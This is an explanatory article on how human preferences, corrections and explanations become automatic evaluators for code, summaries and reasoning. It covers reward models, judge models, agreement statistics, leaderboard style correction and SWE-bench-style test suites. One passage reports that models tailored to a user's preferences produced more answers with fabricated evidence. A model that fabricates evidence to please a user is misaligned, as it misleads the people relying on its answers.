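# Turning human feedback into automatic scores for code, summaries and reasoning

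## What does it mean to turn human feedback into an automatic score?

In machine learning, an evaluator is a procedure that takes a task and a model's output and returns a score without a person judging the output. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use evaluators to compare models and to train them. To compare models, they use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks together with an evaluator that scores the answers. For training, they use evaluators in reinforcement learning, where the model produces many answers, the evaluator scores each one, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both uses require far more scores than people could provide at an affordable cost.

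The standard an evaluator applies still comes from people. Someone chooses between two answers, fixes a mistake or writes down what a good answer must contain, and a developer turns that feedback into a procedure that runs on outputs the person never saw. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe this change as a ladder. On the bottom rung, every training example needs its own human answer, preference or judgement. On the next, a reusable evaluator applies human criteria to many outputs.

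### One bug and three reactions to it

Suppose that someone asks a model for a function that splits a restaurant bill, and the model writes this:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    return total / people
```

The function works for a table of four, but if the number of people is zero, it divides by zero and crashes. One reviewer compares it with a version that checks the number of people before dividing, and picks that version. A second reviewer patches the code to raise the error "number of people must be at least 1". A third leaves the code unchanged and comments that the function must return a clear error when nobody is paying.

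The choice becomes a training pair, consisting of the task, the preferred version and the rejected one. Many such pairs train a reward model. The patch becomes a regression test, a small program that calls the function with zero people and checks that the expected error appears, so that the bug cannot come back unnoticed. The comment becomes a rubric criterion, "returns a clear error when the number of people is zero", which a judge model can mark as met or not met for any version of the function. None of these conversions is automatic. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether the test should accept any error or only the exact one in the patch.

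### What each kind of feedback carries and loses

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan et al., 2023) describes human feedback as a function, h : X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F, that takes a task from X and one or more outputs and returns a piece of feedback from the set F. F may contain two values (good and bad), all possible rankings of the outputs, or any sentence a person could write. The size of F limits how much one piece of feedback can convey.

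A **preference** is a person's choice of one output over another, or a ranking or rating of outputs. It is quick to give, but a choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit (Lee, Boen and Finn, *Feedback Descent*, 2025). It leaves out why the person chose that output and how to fix the other one. If a reviewer prefers one version of a function, the training pair doesn't record whether the reason was its zero check or its tidier variable names. The choice also doesn't show how much better the reviewer thought that version was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with two types of output. Type A is worth 1, and evaluators always see this. Type B is worth 10, but evaluators see this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it to be worth 0. A wins most comparisons, although B's average value is 4 even by the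 evaluators' own judgments. Numerical ratings preserve some of this information about strength, but they take more effort and are less consistent between raters.

A **correction** is a person's change to an output that fixes or improves it, such as a code patch or an edited sentence. It shows where the fault lies and what one acceptable result looks like. The person evidently prefers the corrected version to the original, so a reward model can also learn from the pair. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a general account of how machines can infer goals from human behaviour, goes further and infers that the chosen change must be at least as good as every other change the person could have made. This seems too strong for the bill-splitting patch. A reviewer in a hurry raises an error because that is the habit in Python, without considering whether to return a message instead. A correction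 also doesn't show which of its changes were necessary. It is fairly laborious to produce, and its quality depends on the skill of the person who makes it.

An **explanation** is a person's statement in words of what is good or bad about an output and why. It can convey more than any other kind of feedback because it names the fault and often gives a rule that applies to other outputs too. The comment about zero people, for example, applies to every later version of the function. But explanations lack precision. "A clear error" could mean an exception, a printed message or a special return value. A training procedure also can't maximise free text, so a person or another model has to translate it first. Even so, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports that combining comparisons with written feedback gave better results in summarisation experiments than using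 either alone.

The three kinds roughly match the evaluating, instructing and describing intents in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which classifies feedback along nine dimensions. Evaluative feedback, especially preferences, dominated the language-model work it surveyed.

### Four kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
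| Test suite | A program | Pass or fail on each test; commonly an overall pass only if every test passes |
| Reward model | A task and an output | A number, higher for outputs that people would probably prefer |
| Judge model with a rubric | A task, an output and a criterion | Met or not met; a weighted sum over the criteria gives the score |
| Answer or proof checker | A final answer and a reference answer, or a formal statement and a proof | Match or no match; valid or invalid |

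Research projects often mix scoring methods. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) ran generated programs against the tests supplied with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and accepted a program only if it passed them all. For mathematics, it used Math-Verify, a tool that checks whether two expressions are equivalent. For trivia, science and medical questions, it gave a judge model the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had the judge reply yes or no. It withheld the model's reasoning from the judge because the reasoning might bias the verdict.

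While that judge worked from a reference answer, a judge with a rubric works from criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the judge receives the task's context and a single criterion, then returns 1 or 0. The context may be a question with its answer or the full record of a coding session. Adding up the verdicts requires weights, and whoever sets them decides how much a crash when the number of people is zero counts relative to sloppy rounding of cents.

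A reward model scores outputs without a reference answer or written criteria. It uses parameters fitted to past human preferences, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the difference between two outputs' scores to the probability that a person prefers one over the other. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this typically requires thousands of labels.

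Proof checkers give the firmest verdicts, but only on whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, provides this kind of verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, stresses that the formal statement may not capture the problem someone meant to pose.

The evaluators also differ in how widely one piece of human work can be reused. The regression test for `split_bill` can't score the next programming task. Yang and colleagues observe that, for tests and answer keys in general, scoring is automatic once the target exists, but every new task needs a new target. Reward models and judge models can score answers to tasks that nobody has prepared, and their scores are correspondingly rougher proxies for what people want.

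### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is an evaluator's pass for an output that is in fact wrong. A false reject is its fail for an output that is in fact right. (Much of the literature calls them false positives and false negatives.) Each has a rate:

- false-accept rate = P(evaluator passes the output | the output is wrong)
- false-reject rate = P(evaluator fails the output | the output is right)

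If the tests for the bill-splitting function try only groups of three and four people, the crashing version passes, which is a false accept. If a developer then adds the test made from the patch, and that test requires the exact error the reviewer wrote, a version that returns the message "enter at least one person" fails, although it does what the comment asked for. This false reject results from the decision about how literally to read the patch.

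Evaluators tend to err in one direction, either rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares strings may treat them as different. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most such rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. Test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs, because a program can fail on inputs that no test tries. Judge models also tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts, while a language model in the same role produced 16.2% false rejects and 33.6% false accepts.

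An average score can hide both kinds of error. If 80 of 100 programs are right, a test suite with a false-reject rate of 5% and a false-accept rate of 30% fails four right programs and passes six wrong ones, so 82 pass. The total is only two off, but ten verdicts are wrong. That may be tolerable for ranking models on a benchmark, but not for deciding whether to run a particular program. Training on these verdicts would also reward the six wrong programs.

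Automatic scoring presupposes a definition of "right", which people have to choose. For example, if a model reaches the correct number through a faulty argument, an answer checker that passes it has made no error if only the final answer counts, but has made a false accept if the reasoning must also be sound.

### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Kendall's tau

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers check an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters, human or automatic, give the same verdict. It overstates how well the raters' judgments match when both give one verdict, such as "pass", to nearly every item.

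Suppose that two raters each judge 100 outputs and each pass 90. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, so their raw agreement is 90%. Two raters who passed 90% of items at random, without looking, would agree on a pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and on a fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, or 82% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that level, as a fraction of the distance they could have gone:

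κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The modest 0.44 reflects the raters' disagreement about which outputs failed. Of the ten outputs that one rater failed, the other failed only five. If each rater had passed half of the outputs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

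For judge models, the correction is large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluates 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with human verdicts on the answers, and finds raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. A judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. The average gap is smaller on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench (24 points) and RewardBench (10 points), so converting raw agreement into kappa requires knowing the data behind it.

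Kappa can fall towards zero when almost every item deserves the same verdict, even if the raters agree nearly all the time. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this as a paradox. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes the more basic objection that kappa measures whether two raters are consistent with each other, which is the wrong quantity when the true answers are known. In that case, a developer learns more from the false-accept and false-reject rates. When the true answers are not known, it seems best to report kappa together with the share of items each rater passed.

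Kendall's tau measures agreement between two raters who give scores or rankings. It is the number of pairs of outputs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a person ranks four versions of the bill-splitting function A, B, C, D and an evaluator ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Real values are usually lower. Ryan and colleagues tested several ways of predicting human ratings on five tasks, and their best result for simplified sentences was about 0.32. Leaving ties aside, that means the evaluator ordered about 66% of pairs as people did, compared with the 50% expected from random ordering. The best value for predicting whether programmers accepted a suggested code edit was 0.16.

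People often disagree with one another too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites three studies of language models in which agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. An evaluator's agreement with people therefore needs to be compared with the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement among human raters.

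### History

The first widely used automatic scores for text counted the words an output shared with a reference text written by a person, so the human contribution was the reference. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU for translation in 2002, and Lin introduced ROUGE for summaries in 2004. Counting shared words can miss differences in meaning. For example, "The function crashes when nobody pays" and "the function never crashes when nobody pays" share almost every word but contradict each other. Fernandes and colleagues report that such metrics often fail to track the quality people perceive, particularly once developers have heavily optimised a model against them.

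In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained reward models, which learn to score behaviour, on human comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and game-playing programs. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied it to following instructions in general. Code can instead be scored by running it against tests. Chen and colleagues published HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems with tests, in 2021, and the share of problems solved became the standard measure.

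Judge models became common in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues showed that a strong language model could often replace human raters of chatbot answers. Soon afterwards, researchers began training models with the kinds of tests and answer checkers they had used in benchmarks. The Tülu 3 project named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular.

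### What researchers use now

Older evaluation methods stayed in use as newer ones arrived. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2025, checked samples by hand, and analysed the 3,334 papers on generating open-ended text. The share of these papers using automatic metrics stayed at about 95% throughout the period. Judge models appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. BLEU, by then more than twenty years old, was still used in 62% of the translation papers in 2025.

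The evidence is mixed on whether judge models are replacing human evaluators. Papers that used a judge model were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers that did not, with year, task and conference held constant. The corpus is academic, so it does not show how companies evaluate their own models.

The main analysis leaves out code and mathematics, where answers can be checked by running the code or comparing them with an exact answer. In a separate count of those papers, 33% of the 401 on code generation reported accuracy and 30% reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. Of the 154 on mathematical reasoning, 73% reported accuracy.

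Researchers have used judge models more often than they have checked them against people. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly made this comparison. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge model, and 433 of those also collected human evaluations, but only 254 compared the two. Most of the other 179 measured at least one criterion both ways, so their existing data would probably have allowed a comparison.

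## How do preferences become a score?

A preference is a judgment about which of two outputs is better, but a developer needs a score for each output, including those nobody has compared. Most methods get that score from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers use the formula to train reward models, which score single answers, and to rank whole language models on leaderboards.

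### The Bradley–Terry model

Give each output a positive strength w, and assume that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Strengths that must stay positive are awkward to fit, so write each one as the exponential of a score, w = exp(s), where s can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))) = σ(s_A − s_B)

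where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score can therefore be compared only with other scores from the same set of comparisons. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, faced this problem when a judge model ranked documents separately for each of many search queries. The scores for different queries had no common zero point, and their spreads differed too. To align the scales, they used the judge's answers to the same five yes-or-no questions about every document. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

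The model also treats how often people prefer an output as if it were how much they prefer it. If 60% of people choose A over B, A's score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, however strongly anyone felt. This is why A scores higher in the earlier example with types A and B, although B is worth more on average. A slight preference that nearly everyone shares produces a wider gap in scores than a strong preference that divides people.

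### Training a reward model

For a reward model, the score comes from a neural network, r(x, y), which reads a task x and an output y. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs that people have judged:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the network gives a score of 1.5 to the bill-splitting function that checks for zero people, and 0.5 to the version that crashes. It then predicts a 73% chance that a reviewer will choose the checked version. If the reviewer does, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the reviewer chooses the crashing version, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is nearly three times as large. Training therefore changes the network most when it fails to predict the reviewer's choice.

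This method first worked convincingly for text in summarisation. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on comparisons. But Ziegler's hired raters often disagreed with the researchers about what a good summary was. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much of their effort into fixing this problem. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

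The raters compared summaries of posts from the website Reddit, and the released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. For the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already trained to write summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to raise that number, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's writing. People preferred the resulting summaries to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, with a summariser of 1.3 billion parameters. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, managed 43%. (Pushing the score too far eventually made the summaries worse.)

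The reward model worked well on texts it was not trained on. On news summaries, the larger version agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. It also detected small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models, and did no better than chance on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

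The reward model's weakness was that it undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. When raters improved a summary by editing it and the result was shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

### From votes to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. Each model has a single score, and each vote is a match between two models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the calculation as a logistic regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote becomes a row with +1 in the left-hand model's column, −1 in the right-hand model's column and 0 everywhere else. The regression finds the scores that best predict whether the left-hand model won.

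Leaderboards usually show these scores on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. One unit of the Bradley–Terry score is then about 174 points, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Many models are less than 100 points apart, so Arena shows a range beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

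Such intervals capture sampling noise, but not how much a ranking depends on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and found that dropping about 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, since accidental data loss would not remove exactly those votes, but it suggests that a narrow lead is weak evidence that a model is the best.

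A leaderboard can also hide who disagrees with whom. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two groups of voters who rank six models. In one group, 40% rank one model first and 60% rank it last. In the other, everyone ranks it fourth. Each model's win rate against every other model is the same in both groups, so Bradley–Terry puts that model last in both.

A judge model can replace the human voters. The developer shows it two models' answers to each prompt and records a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a score difference of 1, as with human votes. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) prefers win rates to marks out of 100 because small gaps between marks are hard to interpret and the scale can drift from prompt to prompt. Because the judge's choices may differ from people's, Sood has people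 label a small part of the comparisons and uses their verdicts to correct the judge's win rate for the rest.

When answers are either right or wrong, a judge's choices can produce surprisingly good rankings. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had a fairly weak judge compare models' responses in pairs on five benchmarks, without seeing the known answers. On four benchmarks, the resulting ranking ordered only 6–9% of model pairs differently from a ranking by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it misordered 20% of pairs, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong. Small errors apparently cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so the rankings can help people choose between models even though any single verdict may be wrong.

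### AutoMetrics: a score from fewer than 100 ratings

A reward model needs thousands of comparisons. A team with a new product rarely has that many, and may have only eighty thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. AutoMetrics, a method from Ryan and colleagues, builds an evaluator from that amount of feedback in four steps.

First, a language model reads the task description and the feedback and generates candidate metrics. By default there are 17, all prompts for a judge model: ten with a single criterion, five with a rubric, one with worked examples and one whose wording an optimiser has tuned. The second step adds a bank of 48 published metrics, including the older word-overlap scores. A search program and then a language model use a short description of every metric to pick the 30 that look most relevant.

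The third step combines them by partial least squares, a form of regression suited to having many overlapping predictors and few examples. Let X hold the metrics' scores, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let y hold the human ratings. The method looks for the weights w, with total length 1, whose combined score varies most closely with the ratings:

w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², subject to ‖w‖ = 1

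t = Xw*, β = tᵀy / tᵀt, ŷ = tβ

Here t is the combined score and ŷ is the predicted rating. In this one-component form, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. This keeps the weights steady when data are scarce, but two metrics that measure nearly the same thing are both counted. AutoMetrics fits the regression once, keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits it again. It then discards any generated metric with a negative weight, since each was meant to reward something good. The fourth step is a report of the metrics, their weights and their correlations with people's ratings.

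Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using two language models as its internal judge. The values below are Kendall's tau correlations with human ratings. The plain judge received the instructions written for the human raters.

| Task and dataset | Human feedback | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
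| Simplified sentences (SimpEval) | Rating from 1 to 100 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions (EvalGen) | Thumbs up or down | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code edits (RealHumanEval) | Accepted or rejected | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans (CoGym) | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

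AutoMetrics beats the plain judge in nine of the ten comparisons, but the correlations are low. For code edits, picking the best published metric gave a correlation of 0.14, so the full procedure added very little.

The loss on travel plans with GPT-4o-mini probably comes from too little data. There were only 72 plans, 37 of them for training, so a published metric could match the ratings by chance. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, using only the generated metrics raised the correlation on travel plans from 0.33 to 0.43. AutoMetrics now leaves out the published metrics when a user supplies fewer than 80 examples. Ratings beyond about 80 brought little improvement.

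The paper's headline claim is a gain of up to 33.4% over a judge model, which it attributes to the product descriptions. The printed results don't support that number. The correlation rises from 0.272 to 0.382 with Qwen3-32B, a gain of 40%, and from 0.161 to 0.334 with GPT-4o-mini, a gain of 107%. On code edits, the correlation with Qwen3-32B is nearly six times the plain judge's. Since 0.334 is one of the correlations, somebody may have copied it as a percentage. If so, the mistake understates the gain, but a relative gain on such low correlations would make the method look better than it is anyway.

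Ryan and colleagues also used the metrics as a training signal for an airline-service agent. They tuned it on 25 tasks with an optimiser that makes repeated changes and keeps those that raise the score. The untuned agent solved 60% of 25 further tasks. Tuning against the true measure of success raised this to 68%, and tuning against AutoMetrics raised it to 72%. With so few tasks, the last two figures are indistinguishable. The experiment is also weak evidence about human feedback, because AutoMetrics built its metrics from the true success scores rather than from people's ratings.

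### What a choice does not reveal

Whatever the method, the score can only reflect the choices it is built from. Those choices come without reasons and can favour false answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers and found that both people and language models treated factual errors more leniently than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Following a person's preferences can also reduce accuracy. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) gave models a user's earlier conversations, which showed how that user liked work done. The answers matched the user's standards better, but the share with fabricated evidence rose from 5.8% to about 10%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the data came from only two users and a judge model did the scoring.

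Length and formatting are the confounds with the most evidence. The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers about 137,000 votes on compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Chatbot Arena. It estimates the influence of many features at once, controlling for which model wrote each answer. An answer's odds of winning were 11% higher if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, 8% higher if it was longer by one standard deviation, and 17% higher if its vocabulary was more varied by the same measure. These effects are modest. Between two otherwise equal answers, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%.

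But these effects vary. Among short answers, the same difference in length was associated with 45% higher odds, against 6% among long ones, perhaps because a short answer is more often incomplete. Bold text mattered much less after several turns (3%) than after one (16%). Zilinskas and colleagues warn that users decide whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people more careful. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the platform, adds that some users may vote without reading both answers, and that a faster reply may seem more reliable.

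Reward models and judge models can exaggerate these tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers rewritten to differ in one feature, and compared models' choices with people's. Reward models' choices differed from people's more than 50% of the time for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% of the time for structured formatting, so the models' liking for lists is closer to people's own. Judge models differed most from people on length and vagueness.

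### Correcting for style

The usual correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·d)

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length. The regression estimates γ along with the scores. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, γ accounts for that advantage and the models' scores no longer include it. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word difference counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. When they introduced the correction in 2024, length had by far the largest effect of the features, and GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

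Operators have since added to the list of features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) includes loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 the site began correcting for two biases in votes taken during ordinary chats, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena had left its search leaderboard uncorrected in August 2025, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

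These corrections change rankings. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. It is much less clear whether the new order is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the 38 models they could match, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the index, which fell to 0.70 after correcting for formatting and to 0.64 after correcting for everything they measured. Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven capability measures they tried, although none of those drops was statistically clear.

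The likely reason is that style and quality go together. A stronger model may write a longer answer because it covers more, so a regression that removes the advantage of length also removes some of that quality. Observed votes can't separate the two, so doing that would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Li and colleagues were still only planning randomised trials when they wrote. Until such results exist, it seems right to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. A developer who wants to know which model is more accurate should use tests or answer keys where they exist.

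The corrections may matter less for judge models. When Remeli and Hardt adjusted for style and for the judge's tendency to favour its own model family, their rankings barely changed. Style did affect individual verdicts when both answers were right or both were wrong, which happened in about 60% of comparisons. In an experiment on such pairs, changing whether an answer repeated itself after its final line moved one side's chance of winning from 81% to 29%.

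Another approach is to change how people vote. *SocialArena* (2026), which compares models at role-play, gives raters detailed criteria and requires them to justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. But role-play answers are short and have almost no formatting, so the task may explain this result, rather than the justifications.

### Testing reward models

A reward-model benchmark measures how often the model gives its highest score to the best of several answers to a prompt, where the answers' quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. Most come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on these. The six areas are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. The ties area includes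 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring red over green.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best reached 84% overall in 2025, but only 66% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The benchmark's labels come partly from language models. For factual accuracy, two models had to agree on whether an answer was right, and the researchers checked only a sample.

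Reward models that score well on fixed tests may not predict real users' choices as well. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models' predictions with human votes on arena prompts. The public model predicted the winner in 57% of coding comparisons, which is close to guessing, and 71% of mathematical ones. The proprietary model was right in 74% and 88%. The samples were small, with 195 and 120 pairs.

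Newer benchmarks are often more specialised. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests its models on five benchmarks, including JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs are judged on factual and logical correctness rather than taste. *PRMB* (2026) covers counselling conversations, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers the preferences of individual users.

Developers mostly want to know whether a reward model's high benchmark score leads to a better trained model. For best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, Malik and colleagues found a strong link between benchmark scores and results. The link was weaker for reinforcement learning, where results could drop sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the model in training. Personalized RewardBench reports that its scores have rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results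 and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, though it still outperforms the two alternatives it tested.

*R-Align* (2026) offers one explanation. It studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the quality of the models trained on their verdicts. On one of those benchmarks, a stricter score that also reflected whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Even so, the gap suggests that when a reward model picks the right answer for a bad reason, the model trained on its verdicts will learn the bad reason.

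## How do corrections become a score?

A correction shows what was wrong, supplies one acceptable answer and implies a preference for the corrected version. The size of the change is also a rough measure of how bad the original was. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) therefore gets three training signals from a single edit: an answer to imitate, a preference pair and a cost. Edits are also cheap to collect because people who use a writing or coding assistant fix its drafts for their own purposes, whereas developers usually have to pay annotators to compare outputs.

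To score new programs, developers turn corrections into tests, as with the bill-splitting patch. For text, they measure how far an output is from a corrected version, or they infer from many edits what the editor wants in general. (For reasoning, people can mark the step where an argument goes wrong, which gives a label for each step.)

### From a bug fix to a test suite

GitHub, a website where programmers store and develop code together, holds a huge number of corrections. A user reports a problem in an "issue". A programmer then submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The change often comes with a test for the bug. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such fixes into a benchmark. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

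Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. They then split each pull request into its tests and its reference fix, and ran the tests on the old code twice, once without the fix and once with it. If the patch to the bill-splitting function were a pull request, two of its tests might give these results:

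| Test | Without the fix | With the fix | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `split_bill(90, 0)` raises the new error | Fail | Pass | Fail-to-pass |
| `split_bill(90, 3)` returns 30 | Pass | Pass | Pass-to-pass |

Fail-to-pass tests check that a patch solves the reported problem, and pass-to-pass tests check that it breaks nothing else. A model's patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test of both types. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older feature scores zero.

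Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test and an installation that works. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests, run without the fix, stopped because a name was missing. Such a test probably calls a function that the fix introduced. If the reviewer had moved the check into a new function, `validate_people`, and the test called it, a model that had read only the issue could not guess the name. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes an automatic pipeline for building coding tasks, warns that keeping tasks with missing names can make models look worse than they are.

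After all the filters, 2,294 tasks remained. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so the judgment of whether a model solved the reported problem often depends on a single test that a programmer wrote to check one particular fix.

### Tasks from developers' own sessions

Requests to a coding assistant tend to be shorter and vaguer than GitHub issues, which people write for other programmers. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) applies the SWE-bench method to sessions at Meta in which a developer gave an AI assistant one request and later merged the resulting code. The task is the developer's exact request, and the merged change is the reference fix. The assistant may have written most of that change, so the human contribution is largely the decision to accept it.

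Meta's search services and compilers don't support old versions of its code for long, so REAP removes the one merged change from the current code and regularly repeats the whole selection. This repetition rules out checking every task by hand, as 90 software engineers did for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. They looked for vague issues, unreliable test environments and tests that reject correct solutions.

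REAP uses language models for this screening. One checks whether a request can be evaluated with tests, and another checks whether each test depends on the changed code. The remaining tests then run three times without the change, and a test counts as fail-to-pass only if it fails the third time. The first two runs are a warm-up, because early runs often fail for reasons such as server errors. If such a failure counted, even an empty patch would later pass the test.

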